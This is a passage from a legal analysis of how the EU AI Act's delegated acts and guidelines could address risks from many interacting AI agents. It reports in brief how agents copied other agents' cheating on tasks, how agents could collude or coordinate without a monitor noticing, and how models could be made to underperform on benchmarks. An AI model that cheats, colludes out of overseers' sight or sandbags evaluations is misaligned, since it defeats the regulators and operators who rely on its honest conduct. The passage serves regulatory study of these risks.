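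Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should rise as the most advanced models improve if it is meant to give regulators an early look at the newest capabilities. But if the aim is to cover every model that can do a certain amount of harm, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because a model that could help an attacker last year can still do so after a better one appears. The first purpose fits better with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues accept that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller models, but they would use designation to cover those models and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

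Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as the best available first filter for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, since regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Sara Hooker (2024), whose critique Erben and colleagues discuss, objects that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis. Both sides can be right, because a filter that is useful for finding frontier models can be nearly useless for finding the models behind an ecosystem risk.

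Raising the threshold would weaken the Act's coverage of agent ecosystems. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. The rest include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models of that class are cheaper to run than the largest ones, so they are well suited to running large numbers of routine agents.

The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least 2025. According to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation. The first development is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Pinsent Masons thought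 that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

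### Adding benchmarks

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. These could matter more for agents than the compute threshold, because a benchmark can measure what a model does. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing models on a varied set of existing benchmarks and applying principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related scores to a few underlying ones. The Commission could then compare any model's general capability with the frontier, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

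Such scores come from testing one model at a time, so they would miss the effects Vaid found when a model works alongside other agents. But Article 51(3) does not require a benchmark to test a model alone. The Commission could add one that measures how well a group of agents built on the model can divide up a cyberattack, or coordinate without a monitor noticing. This benchmark would fit both the Commission's power and the definition, because it would measure capabilities on which the most advanced models are likely to score highest.

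According to Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks could also take into account how a provider will place the model on the market or how many users it may affect. An indicator for models that providers sell mainly for running agents therefore seems possible, at least alongside a measure of capability.

Benchmarks have practical weaknesses that compute figures lack. Erben and colleagues note that results depend on the wording of prompts, that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform, and that nobody can run a benchmark before the model exists. The results of group tests would probably depend even more on the test setup, since they also vary with which other agents take part.

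### The seven designation criteria

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the threshold and the capability test miss it. It must consider seven criteria when doing so. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, sets them out in full.

| Annex XIII | Criterion | Does it bear on agents? |
|---|---|---|
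| (a) | Number of parameters | Hardly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Hardly |
| (c) | Computation used for training, or an estimate from its cost, duration or energy use | No, it covers only training |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type | Hardly |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability to new tasks, **autonomy, scalability and the tools the model has access to** | Yes, most directly |
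| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach, **presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union** | Yes, since businesses deploy many agents |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Partly, since one user can run many agents |

Criterion (e) already describes an agent fairly well, and the European Commission cites it for its view that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Its reference to scalability is less clear, because the Act doesn't define the term. It could mean that a company can run very many copies of a model, which is relevant to ecosystems, or that a model improves with more computation, which has little to do with them.

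The presumption in criterion (f) is a low bar by industry standards. It applies once the provider has made the model available to 10,000 businesses, whether or not they use it, so a mid-sized model on a popular cloud platform could plausibly meet that threshold. But the presumption settles only criterion (f), and the Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment.

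The Commission may be able to designate a model for its reach alone, even if its capabilities are ordinary. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act allows reach to count as a factor in its own right. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" an impact, and recital 111 treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission similarly says in its published answers on general-purpose models that systemic risks can also come from other models with "an equivalent impact".

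The case for designating models on impact is good, because the word "or" in Article 51 would have little purpose if every designated model needed frontier capabilities. The objection is that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Even after designation, a provider whose model was designated only for its reach could use this definition to argue that a model with ordinary capabilities has no "systemic risks" to assess and mitigate.

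Röttger and colleagues were mainly concerned with biased chatbots that gradually shape what millions of people believe. Their measure of reach shows how poorly the existing criteria fit agents. They count people who interact directly with a model, and prefer this to counting requests because one user can make many requests. A company that runs 100,000 agents from one account would therefore count as one user. They also acknowledge that their count for API access can fall well short of a model's actual reach.

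### Three possible new criteria

The Commission could try to close this gap by amending Annex XIII. Article 52(4) lets it do so "by specifying and updating the criteria set out in that Annex". This wording is narrower than that of Articles 6(6) and 7(1), which allow the Commission to add new conditions and new high-risk uses, because Article 52(4) does not mention adding anything. One can argue that updating a list normally includes adding to it, but it would be safer to write each new criterion as a more precise version of an existing one, as in these hypothetical drafts.

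| Subject | Draft wording | Existing criterion it would specify |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | The highest number of copies of the model that act as AI agents in the Union at the same time | Scalability, in (e) |
| Share of agent traffic | The model's share of messages and transactions in the Union between AI agents of different operators | Impact due to reach, in (f) |
| Behaviour among other agents | The model's results in standard tests alongside agents built on the same model and on other models | Benchmarks and evaluations, in (e) |

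**Agents running at once.** This draft fits the power well if scalability includes running many copies. It would also correct the count of users, since the company with 100,000 agents would count as 100,000 users. A provider that hosts its own model could probably produce the figure from its records, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download could not.

The draft fits the definition of systemic risk less well. A large number of agents is evidence of a model's reach, which can support a finding of significant impact on the Union market, but it isn't evidence of high-impact capabilities. The number also doesn't reflect whether the agents interact. A thousand agents that trade with each other are a more likely source of ecosystem risk than a million that each sort one person's email.

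**Share of agent traffic.** A model's share of traffic measures the problem more directly because it counts only agents that interact. If half of all purchasing agents run on one model, a single flaw can affect half the market at once. That is a significant impact due to reach, and arguably it also spreads at scale, so the draft has a reasonable link to the definition.

The Commission would struggle to calculate one model's share because it would need to know the total traffic between agents of different operators, and nobody has that figure. Röttger and colleagues reject public data and surveys even for the simpler task of counting a model's users, and they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand regular user figures from providers. A model's status would also depend on what its competitors do, making it hard for a provider to know its duties in advance. And the measure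 would miss an ecosystem of a thousand models with 0.1% of the traffic each.

**Behaviour among other agents.** Criterion (e) already covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", so a new type of test would fit well within the wording, provided it measures a capability. A test of the ability to coordinate in secret would qualify. A test of the tendency to copy another agent's cheating is more doubtful, because that tendency is a habit and the Act's definition refers to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.

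Vaid found that small open models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't. A criterion based on copying could therefore favour designating the small models over the frontier one, which is nearly the reverse of what the definition describes. The Commission could argue that the small models have an equivalent impact when companies deploy them widely, but it would then also need evidence of their reach.

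The test also has to be stable enough to survive a legal challenge. Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's networks, so a small change in the setup can greatly alter the result. The AI Office would need to fix the task, the other agents and the number of rounds, and repeat the test often enough to show that the result is due to the model rather than the setup.

The third draft is the most useful, especially combined with the first. Together they would show that a model behaves dangerously in groups and that groups of it exist. But the Commission could make a first designation on similar grounds without a delegated act, since the current criterion (e) mentions autonomy, scalability and tools. New wording would mainly make designations more predictable and easier to defend in court.

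None of these changes appears to be close. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document had de-prioritised the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. According to LexisNexis, it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption during 2026. De-prioritising the criteria is awkward for proposals to raise the compute threshold, because the main argument for raising it is that designation can deal with the smaller models below it.

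### What a provider must do once its model is in the category

If the Commission designates the 70-billion-parameter model, its provider takes on the four duties in Article 55, which include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Pinsent Masons notes that if the model is free and open-source, the provider also loses the Act's exemptions for such models.

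The reference to "use" matters most for agents. A provider has to examine large-scale use by customers as a source of risk, so it can't argue that its model is safe until a customer turns it into an agent. The provider could test groups of agents before release and train the model to report a faulty task instead of copying a cheat. If it hosts the model, it could also watch for accounts whose agents coordinate in harmful ways.

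But each provider has to assess only its own model. Even if all three agents' models in the earlier example of the retailer, the supplier and the bank were in the category, Article 55 wouldn't require their providers to test together or share what they find.

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, which it lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can request information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risks, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

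Withdrawal is the only measure here that could affect a large part of an ecosystem at once. If many harmful agents run on the same hosted model, withdrawing that model would stop them all, whoever operates them. It would also stop every harmless agent on the model, so the Commission would presumably use it only in an emergency. Withdrawal would do little about copies of an open model that companies have already downloaded.

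### Asking for data on multi-agent behaviour

The Commission has another route that doesn't depend on systemic risk. Annex XI lists what providers of general-purpose models must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what they must tell companies that build on their models. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend both annexes in light of evolving technological developments, which clearly include the spread of agents.

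Annex XII needs only a small change. It already requires a description of how the model "interacts, or can be used to interact, with hardware or software" outside the model, which includes another company's agent. The European Commission could require the description to cover other AI agents explicitly, including known failures when agents built on the model work with agents built on other models. The start-up that builds a purchasing agent would then know which failures to guard against.

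Annex XI has two parts. The first applies to providers of general-purpose models generally and covers matters such as design, training data, computation and energy use. The second applies only to models with systemic risk and covers evaluation results and adversarial testing. A new item in the second part could require the provider to report separately how often the model cheats, colludes or passes on false information both when it runs alone and when it runs in a group. The two rates can differ greatly, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

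The Commission could also put the new item in the first part, which would extend it to models far below the compute threshold without designating any of them. This is the main advantage of the documentation route. But Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so many of the small models that people can download and run cheaply as agents would remain exempt.

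The figures would be of little use if each provider used its own test. Article 53(5) lets the Commission detail how to measure and calculate them so that documentation is comparable and verifiable. It refers "in particular" to computation and energy use, so it can also cover other figures. The Commission would need two delegated acts, one to add the item to Annex XI and another to specify how to measure it.

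A provider might object that this documentation requirement is in effect a duty to run new tests. The objection is weak for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 already requires providers to evaluate them. It is stronger for other models, because Article 53 requires providers to document their testing process and evaluation results but does not generally require any particular evaluation. A cautious Commission would ask providers of these other models only to report the group tests they have run, or to state that they have run none.

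Even this would give the AI Office information that no company has. The Office can request the documentation from every provider, so it could compare how rival companies' models behave in the same group test and see which combinations need closer study. But the data would describe models in a laboratory, not the agents actually trading with one another, so it would help the Office anticipate an ecosystem failure more than trace one.

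The Commission is no closer to using its power to detail measurement methods than it is to changing the designation criteria. The most obvious first use would be a method for estimating energy consumption, which Article 53(5) singles out, but Bertuzzi reports that the Commission's internal document de-prioritised that too.

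## Changing which agent systems count as high-risk and what they must document

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, regardless of how capable its model is. The provider of a hiring agent has the same duties whether the agent runs on a frontier model or on one with eight billion parameters, so these rules can cover systems built on small models that fall below the compute threshold. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses, the exemption from that list and the documentation requirements for providers.

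### How Annex III classifies a system

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The annex groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas isn't high-risk unless its use is on the list, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe as exhaustive. In education, for example, a system that evaluates university applications is high-risk, but a chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements is not.

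Providers classify their own systems before selling them or putting them into service, and national authorities supervise this. According to the draft, adding a human approver doesn't take a use off the list, so a hiring agent that needs a manager's consent for every rejection is still performing a listed use.

Probably none of the three agents in the earlier example of the retailer, the supplier and the bank is high-risk. Annex III has no area for ordinary trade between companies. It lists systems that assess creditworthiness, but only for natural persons, so an agent that checks whether the retailer can pay its bills is not covered.

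### What Article 7 allows

Article 7(1) lets the Commission add or modify a use if the systems are "intended to be used in any of the areas listed in Annex III" and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from the systems already listed. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided that this doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

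The Act doesn't say which listed systems to use for the comparison. They range from software that places targeted job advertisements to software that helps officials examine asylum claims. If matching the least risky entry is enough, the test is fairly easy to meet. The Commission would be safest comparing a new use with the most similar listed system in the same area.

Financial loss alone isn't grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. If fuel retailers' agents kept raising prices in response to one another, they could cost drivers a great deal without affecting anyone's health or safety. The Commission would have to argue that this harms a fundamental right, such as the right to property, and that argument seems weak when the increase is a few cents a litre.

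Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for assessing the risk. They include how widely people use the system, what data it processes, how many people it could harm, whether they can opt out, and whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and how well existing Union law prevents or remedies the harm. The Act doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion.

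Point (d) is the criterion that fits agents best. It covers how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override a decision that may lead to harm. Most agents are highly autonomous almost by definition, but whether a human can override them depends more on the setting. A manager can reject a purchase waiting for approval, but can't easily override an order that a supplier's agent has already accepted and passed on to a factory. Point (i), which covers how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, therefore often leads to the same answer. Under that point, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

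Human override is even harder when agents interact. If agents from fifty companies react to one another, the person overseeing each agent can stop only that agent, not the whole exchange. The Commission could reasonably consider the possibility of override poor in such cases, since stopping one agent may not prevent the harm.

But the criteria all refer to "an AI system", and none mentions harm that several systems cause together. This matters most for point (e), which covers whether the use of a system has already caused harm or significant concern. When several agents contribute to a loss, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused it, so each type of agent can appear to have caused no harm. The Commission may also rely on "other reports", which could include laboratory work such as Vaid's experiments on cheating, although those involved programming problems and no harm to people.

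The Commission may also have to wait before it uses this power. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* lists 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply, the same day as the duties for Annex III systems. One can argue for an earlier date, because the five-year delegation began in August 2024 and Article 6(5), in the same part of the Act, set the Commission a deadline of February 2026. The Commission can prepare a draft now in either case.

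### Three candidate entries

The wording below is hypothetical. It tests how far the area headings stretch.

| Candidate | Possible entry | Area heading | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that allocate work among people | Systems that assign tasks or shifts to workers without prior human approval | Employment | Delegated act, though the list already covers part of it |
| Agents that run parts of critical infrastructure | Systems that control supply, demand or traffic without prior human approval | Critical infrastructure | Delegated act |
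| Agents that buy and negotiate for consumers | Systems that conclude contracts for private individuals | None for ordinary shopping; essential services for some contracts | New law for ordinary shopping; possibly a delegated act for essential services |

Annex III already lists systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The European Commission's draft counts punctuality, response times and customer ratings among these, and includes self-employed people who work through platforms. An agent that gives the best shifts to the highest-rated couriers is therefore high-risk today, while one that allocates work only by availability, distance or possession of a forklift licence is not.

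Suppose a courier works for three delivery platforms, and each platform's agent assigns jobs by distance and availability alone. Each agent's assignments are reasonable, but together they produce a fourteen-hour day of rushed deliveries. This is an ecosystem risk to the courier's health, and the entry in the table would cover all three agents. It also clearly falls within the employment area.

It is harder to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify listing. Platform workers often depend on the outcome and have little bargaining power, which favours listing. But the recital behind the current entry mainly addresses discrimination, careers and livelihoods, and allocation by distance raises those concerns less. The Commission would need evidence that neutral allocation harms workers' health about as much as the listed uses harm their rights. Even with listing, each provider still wouldn't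 see a courier's total hours, although it could reasonably design its agent to ask about them.

An agent that assigns tasks only to other agents would remain outside the list. The area covers people's employment, so the Commission couldn't use it to regulate how software agents divide work among themselves.

The current entry on infrastructure covers only "safety components" in the management of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's draft, such a component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system that adjusts traffic lights qualifies, but one that only analyses traffic flows does not. A member state must also have identified the operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running.

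One of the draft's examples, a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, comes very close to an ecosystem risk. Market players act on the forecasts, and the draft recognises that a malfunction could mislead them, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk because there is no direct link between the system and the harm. This reasoning would exclude most ecosystem risks, because they nearly always work through other parties' reactions.

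This exclusion may not fit the Act as amended. Under Article 6(1b), which the Digital Omnibus added two months after the draft, systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety" qualify as safety components, even if they would otherwise count as optimisation tools. A long power cut endangers people who rely on medical equipment at home. However, the European Parliament and Council explain in recital 7 that they changed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk.

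A delegated act could settle the matter by listing agents that control or forecast the grid as a separate use. The area heading is simply "Critical infrastructure", so a new entry need not be limited to safety components. The case on risk is strong because a failure could affect very many people and nobody can opt out of the grid. The main objection is political, since Parliament and the Council have only just narrowed the category and could veto an act that widened it again.

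The entry would still miss many small operators. If thousands of home batteries and car chargers run on agents from different companies, they may all start charging when the price falls, and demand will jump. Few of those companies are likely to be critical entities. The Commission derives the critical-entity condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. A delegated act can't change that definition, but the Commission could read it more loosely.

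Listing would at least help investigators with the agents it did cover. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, suspend their use if they appear dangerous, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. After a failure involving ten listed agents, an authority could compare ten sets of logs, which it often can't do today.

**Buying for consumers.** None of the areas listed in Annex III covers ordinary shopping, so an agent that buys shoes or flights can't meet the first condition in Article 7(1), however much harm it might do. To cover such agents, Parliament and the Council would have to add a new area heading, which the Commission could propose after its 2028 review of the headings.

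Agents that negotiate some contracts may fit the fifth area of Annex III, "access to and enjoyment of essential private services". This area already lists systems that price life and health insurance for individuals. If a customer's agent negotiates with an insurer's pricing agent, only the insurer's agent is high-risk. The Commission could arguably use a delegated act to list agents that negotiate health insurance or electricity contracts for individuals.

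An equivalent risk would be hard to show, though. The systems now listed in this area mostly let an organisation judge people who can't avoid the result, whereas consumers choose their own agents and can stop using them. EU consumer law already lets people withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days. The criterion on power imbalance fits especially badly, because it compares the affected person with the deployer, and a private user isn't a deployer. For the same reason, listing these agents would give their providers duties, but nobody would have a deployer's duty to monitor them.

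A better argument for listing is that the agent's maker may have its own interests. A maker that earns commission from insurers could steer customers towards poor cover, which they might discover only when they fall ill. That risk seems comparable to unfair insurance pricing, but it comes more from one badly designed agent than from many agents interacting.

### The exemption for low-risk systems

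A system with a listed use escapes high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
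- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement in the Digital Omnibus but reduced the information providers must enter.

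Agents could make the exemption easy to abuse. A company could split a hiring system into one agent that files applications, one that extracts candidates' qualifications and one that ranks candidates. The first two might each qualify for the exemption on their own. The European Commission's draft treats such linked agents as one system and denies the exemption to parts that together influence an individual decision.

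The condition for preparatory tasks also assumes that someone will make a separate assessment afterwards. Under the draft, a list of relevant laws counts as preparatory, but a recommendation on a particular case does not. This distinction works reasonably well if a person reads the list and thinks about it. But if another agent reads the list and acts on it within a second, a mistake in the list can determine the outcome.

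The Commission can change the four conditions by delegated act. Article 6(6) lets it add or modify conditions when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. For example, it could add a condition exempting agents that only book interview times, if the existing ones don't already cover them. Article 6(7) requires it to delete a condition when similar evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. Under Article 6(8), no change may lower the overall level of protection.

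These powers are better suited to widening the exemption than to narrowing it for agents. Article 6(6) allows the Commission to modify the conditions, but only on evidence that some systems are harmless. Article 6(7) addresses harm, but it only allows the Commission to delete a condition for all systems, not just for agents. Deleting the condition for preparatory tasks would make simple search and indexing tools high-risk along with autonomous agents.

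The Commission can't solve this by adding a rule that agents acting without human approval never qualify for the exemption, like the existing rule for systems that profile people. The profiling rule is in the third subparagraph of Article 6(3), and both of the Commission's amending powers cover only the second. It could try to modify the existing conditions so that they apply only when a person reviews the output, but a provider could object that Article 6(6) doesn't allow the Commission to tighten conditions based on evidence of harm.

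### Intended purpose and the general-purpose agent

Annex III mostly lists systems "intended to be used" for particular purposes. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If the provider of a general-purpose agent describes it as an office assistant and never mentions hiring or credit, then on a literal reading the agent isn't high-risk, even if thousands of customers use it to rank job applicants.

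Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will "be deemed to also encompass high ...". This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that providers can't avoid high-risk classification through broad disclaimers or generic contractual exclusions.

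The draft's approach is sensible but legally vulnerable. A provider's silence about hiring is weak evidence that it intends its agent for hiring. The Act also has a separate category for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition is outside the intended purpose. A provider could argue in court that the draft wrongly treats uses it could have predicted as uses it intended, and the guidelines wouldn't bind the court.

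Even if the draft's reading is right, a provider can still avoid high-risk status by clearly excluding each listed use in all its materials and no longer advertising those uses. Most makers of general-purpose agents will probably do this, because otherwise they would have to meet the high-risk requirements for a product that most customers use for low-risk tasks such as writing emails.

A delegated act can't amend the definition of intended purpose, but it could make high-risk classification depend less on it. The entry for remote biometric identification uses the words "intended to be used" only in an exclusion, and the Commission could draft a new entry in the same way. It couldn't drop intention altogether, since Article 7(1) requires the systems to be intended for use in one of the eight areas. But an entry could cover any agent that is sold for managing staff and can rank workers, whether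 or not its maker mentions ranking. An agent sold for general office work would still not be covered unless a court accepted the draft's broader reading.

### When Article 25 shifts the duties

When a customer puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use, the provider's duties can pass to the customer. Article 25(1) treats a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

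- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose matters most for agents. If a recruitment firm sets up an office agent to rank applicants, even though the maker excludes this use, the firm replaces the maker as the provider of that specific system. The firm must then carry out risk management, write the technical documentation and have the system assessed.

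The maker must normally help the new provider. Under Article 25(2), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the current text, this includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the maker is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which is the same exclusion that keeps it out of the high-risk class. A recruitment firm with twenty employees could therefore have to document an agent that it can't examine.

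Article 25(4) offers another way to get the information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. The recruitment firm could rely on this, but a maker that forbids high-risk use has little reason to sign. The rule also covers only suppliers. If the firm's agent exchanges messages with a job board's agent, the job board hasn't supplied a component and has no obligation to the firm under this provision.

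Article 25 also doesn't make clear who has changed an agent's purpose when the agent itself chooses a high-risk use. Suppose a warehouse manager tells a general-purpose agent to fill next week's shifts, and the agent decides to rank workers by past punctuality. The agent's maker has excluded this use, and the manager didn't ask for it. The manager arguably changed the agent's purpose by giving it a staffing job, but filling shifts by availability alone isn't a listed high-risk use. It is even less clear who changed the purpose if a staffing agency's agent requests the ranking from the warehouse's agent.

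The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could answer such questions. A rule that deployers are responsible for whatever methods their agents choose would at least be clear, though harsh on small companies. The Commission can't make that rule binding on its own, because its only delegated power over Article 25, in Article 2(13), lets it limit duties for AI in regulated products but not add any.

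### What the technical documentation must cover

The provider of a high-risk system must write the technical documentation described in Annex IV. Point 1(b) already requires a description of how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware or software, "including with other AI systems". The similar item for general-purpose models in Annex XII doesn't mention AI systems.

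However, this item is part of Annex IV's "general description" and is required only "where applicable". A provider could probably satisfy it by writing that its agent exchanges messages with other agents through a standard protocol. Other parts of the Annex require test reports, a description of foreseeable sources of risk and a plan for monitoring the system after sale, but none specifically requires tests alongside other companies' agents.

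Article 11(3) lets the Commission amend Annex IV when technical progress makes this necessary to provide all the information needed to check a system against the high-risk requirements. Each new item must therefore help show whether a system meets one of those requirements. Several items on interaction would do so.

| Possible new item | Requirement it would help to check |
|---|---|
| The kinds of outside agents the system is designed to deal with, and the limits on what it may agree with them | Risk management, including foreseeable misuse through interaction (Article 9) |
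| How the logs identify the agent on the other side of an exchange | Record-keeping (Article 12) |
| What happens to unfinished transactions when a person stops the system | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Results of tests alongside agents built on other models | Resilience to errors from interaction with other systems (Article 15) |

The item on logs would probably achieve the most for the effort involved. If each company's records identified the other agents involved, an authority could match the records after an incident. Without that information, six months of logs from ten companies might be nearly useless. The item on testing would reveal more about future risks, but nobody could compare providers' results until they used common test methods.

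The Commission couldn't use Article 11(3) to collect market-wide data, such as how many purchasing agents rely on the same model. No high-risk requirement depends on that figure. Providers also write the documentation for authorities and assessment bodies, so a company wouldn't learn from it how its agent behaves when it interacts with a competitor's. The amendment would apply only to high-risk systems, so it wouldn't cover the retailer's, supplier's or bank's agents.

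Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design. Any new Annex IV items on interaction would need to be on this form too. Many companies that build agents are start-ups, so the documentation could otherwise omit these items for many of the agents where the Commission most needs the information.

### The code for agentic AI

Annex XIV, the list of codes for outside assessment bodies, is the only part of the Act that mentions agentic AI. A body applies to a national authority for particular codes, and if it meets the requirements, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. The body can assess only the systems its codes cover.

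The European Parliament and Council describe three groups of codes in recital 43. AIP codes cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AIB codes cover biometric systems, and AIH codes describe the underlying technology. A body can combine codes from different groups. For example, to assess an emotion recognition system that works as an agent, it would apply for AIB 0203 for the use and AIH 0401 for the technology.

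AIH 0401 is the code that names agentic AI, but it doesn't make an agent high-risk or require its provider to do anything. A provider whose system isn't otherwise high-risk can ignore the code.

The code AIH 0401 has no effect even for many high-risk agents. The provider of a hiring agent, for example, assesses its own system, so no outside body is involved. The Commission could use Article 43(6) to extend outside assessment to hiring systems. The code would then help determine which bodies could assess hiring agents.

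At present, an assessment body could obtain the code AIH 0401 based on experience with single agents. If the Commission used Article 30(2) to add a separate code for systems that work with other companies' agents, authorities could check whether a body has the staff and methods to test how agents interact. The Commission could probably add this code before it can amend Annex III, because the later start date for the high-risk rules doesn't cover the part of the Act that contains Article 30.

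## What guidelines and the code of practice can do

Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act, but neither can veto guidelines. The Commission can also use guidelines to explain the definitions in Article 3, which it can't amend through delegated acts. Many of the hardest questions about agents, such as whether three linked agents are one "AI system" and who their "provider" is, depend on those definitions.

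### How much force guidelines have

The European Commission states in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company may therefore ignore them and defend its own reading in court, but three judgments show why that is risky.

In Grimaldi (C-322/88, 1989), a worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on the national list of occupational diseases. Two Commission recommendations from the 1960s supported the claim. The Court of Justice held that recommendations give people no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take them into account, especially when they clarify national law or supplement binding Union rules. Guidelines on the AI Act also supplement binding rules, so a national court hearing a dispute about an agent would probably have to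 consider them.

In Dansk Rørindustri (C-189/02 P, 2005), the Commission had used its own published guidelines to calculate fines for a cartel of heating-pipe makers. The Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing such rules, and can't depart from them in a particular case without reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. So if the Commission published a lenient reading of the AI Act, it could hardly fine a company for relying on it.

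That limit applies only to the Commission, which wrote the guidelines, and not to the national authorities that supervise many agents. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects those authorities to follow the guidelines anyway, and Article 99(1) requires governments to take guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

The third case, FBF (C-911/19, 2021), shows how a company can challenge guidelines. The French banking federation objected to the European Banking Authority's guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products, after the French supervisor announced that it would apply them. The Court held that nobody can seek the annulment of non-binding guidelines directly, but that a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid. It upheld the guidelines because the Authority had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it. The Commission's power to issue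 guidelines on the AI Act is broader than the Authority's, but the same principle should stop it from creating new duties through guidelines. The Court annulled the rescue rules in C-355/10 even though they were called guidelines.

A workable test of whether guidelines only interpret the Act is whether a court could reach the same reading from the Act's text alone. A reading that adds a duty or a responsible person is an amendment.

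### What the Commission has to explain

Article 96(1) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the Act's practical implementation, "in particular" on seven subjects. Articles 6(5) and 72(3) add two more. The words "in particular" leave room for other subjects, so the Commission could publish guidelines on agents without a new mandate. It must involve the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can update guidelines when it considers this necessary.

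| Provision | Subject | Question about interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| 96(1)(a) | Requirements for high-risk systems, duties along the value chain and, since July 2026, deployers' duties | Must a provider test its agent alongside others? |
| 96(1)(b) | Banned practices | When does an agent manipulate people unlawfully? |
| 96(1)(c) | Substantial modification | Does an agent that learns from other agents need a new assessment? |
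| 96(1)(d) | Transparency | When must an agent disclose that it is an AI? |
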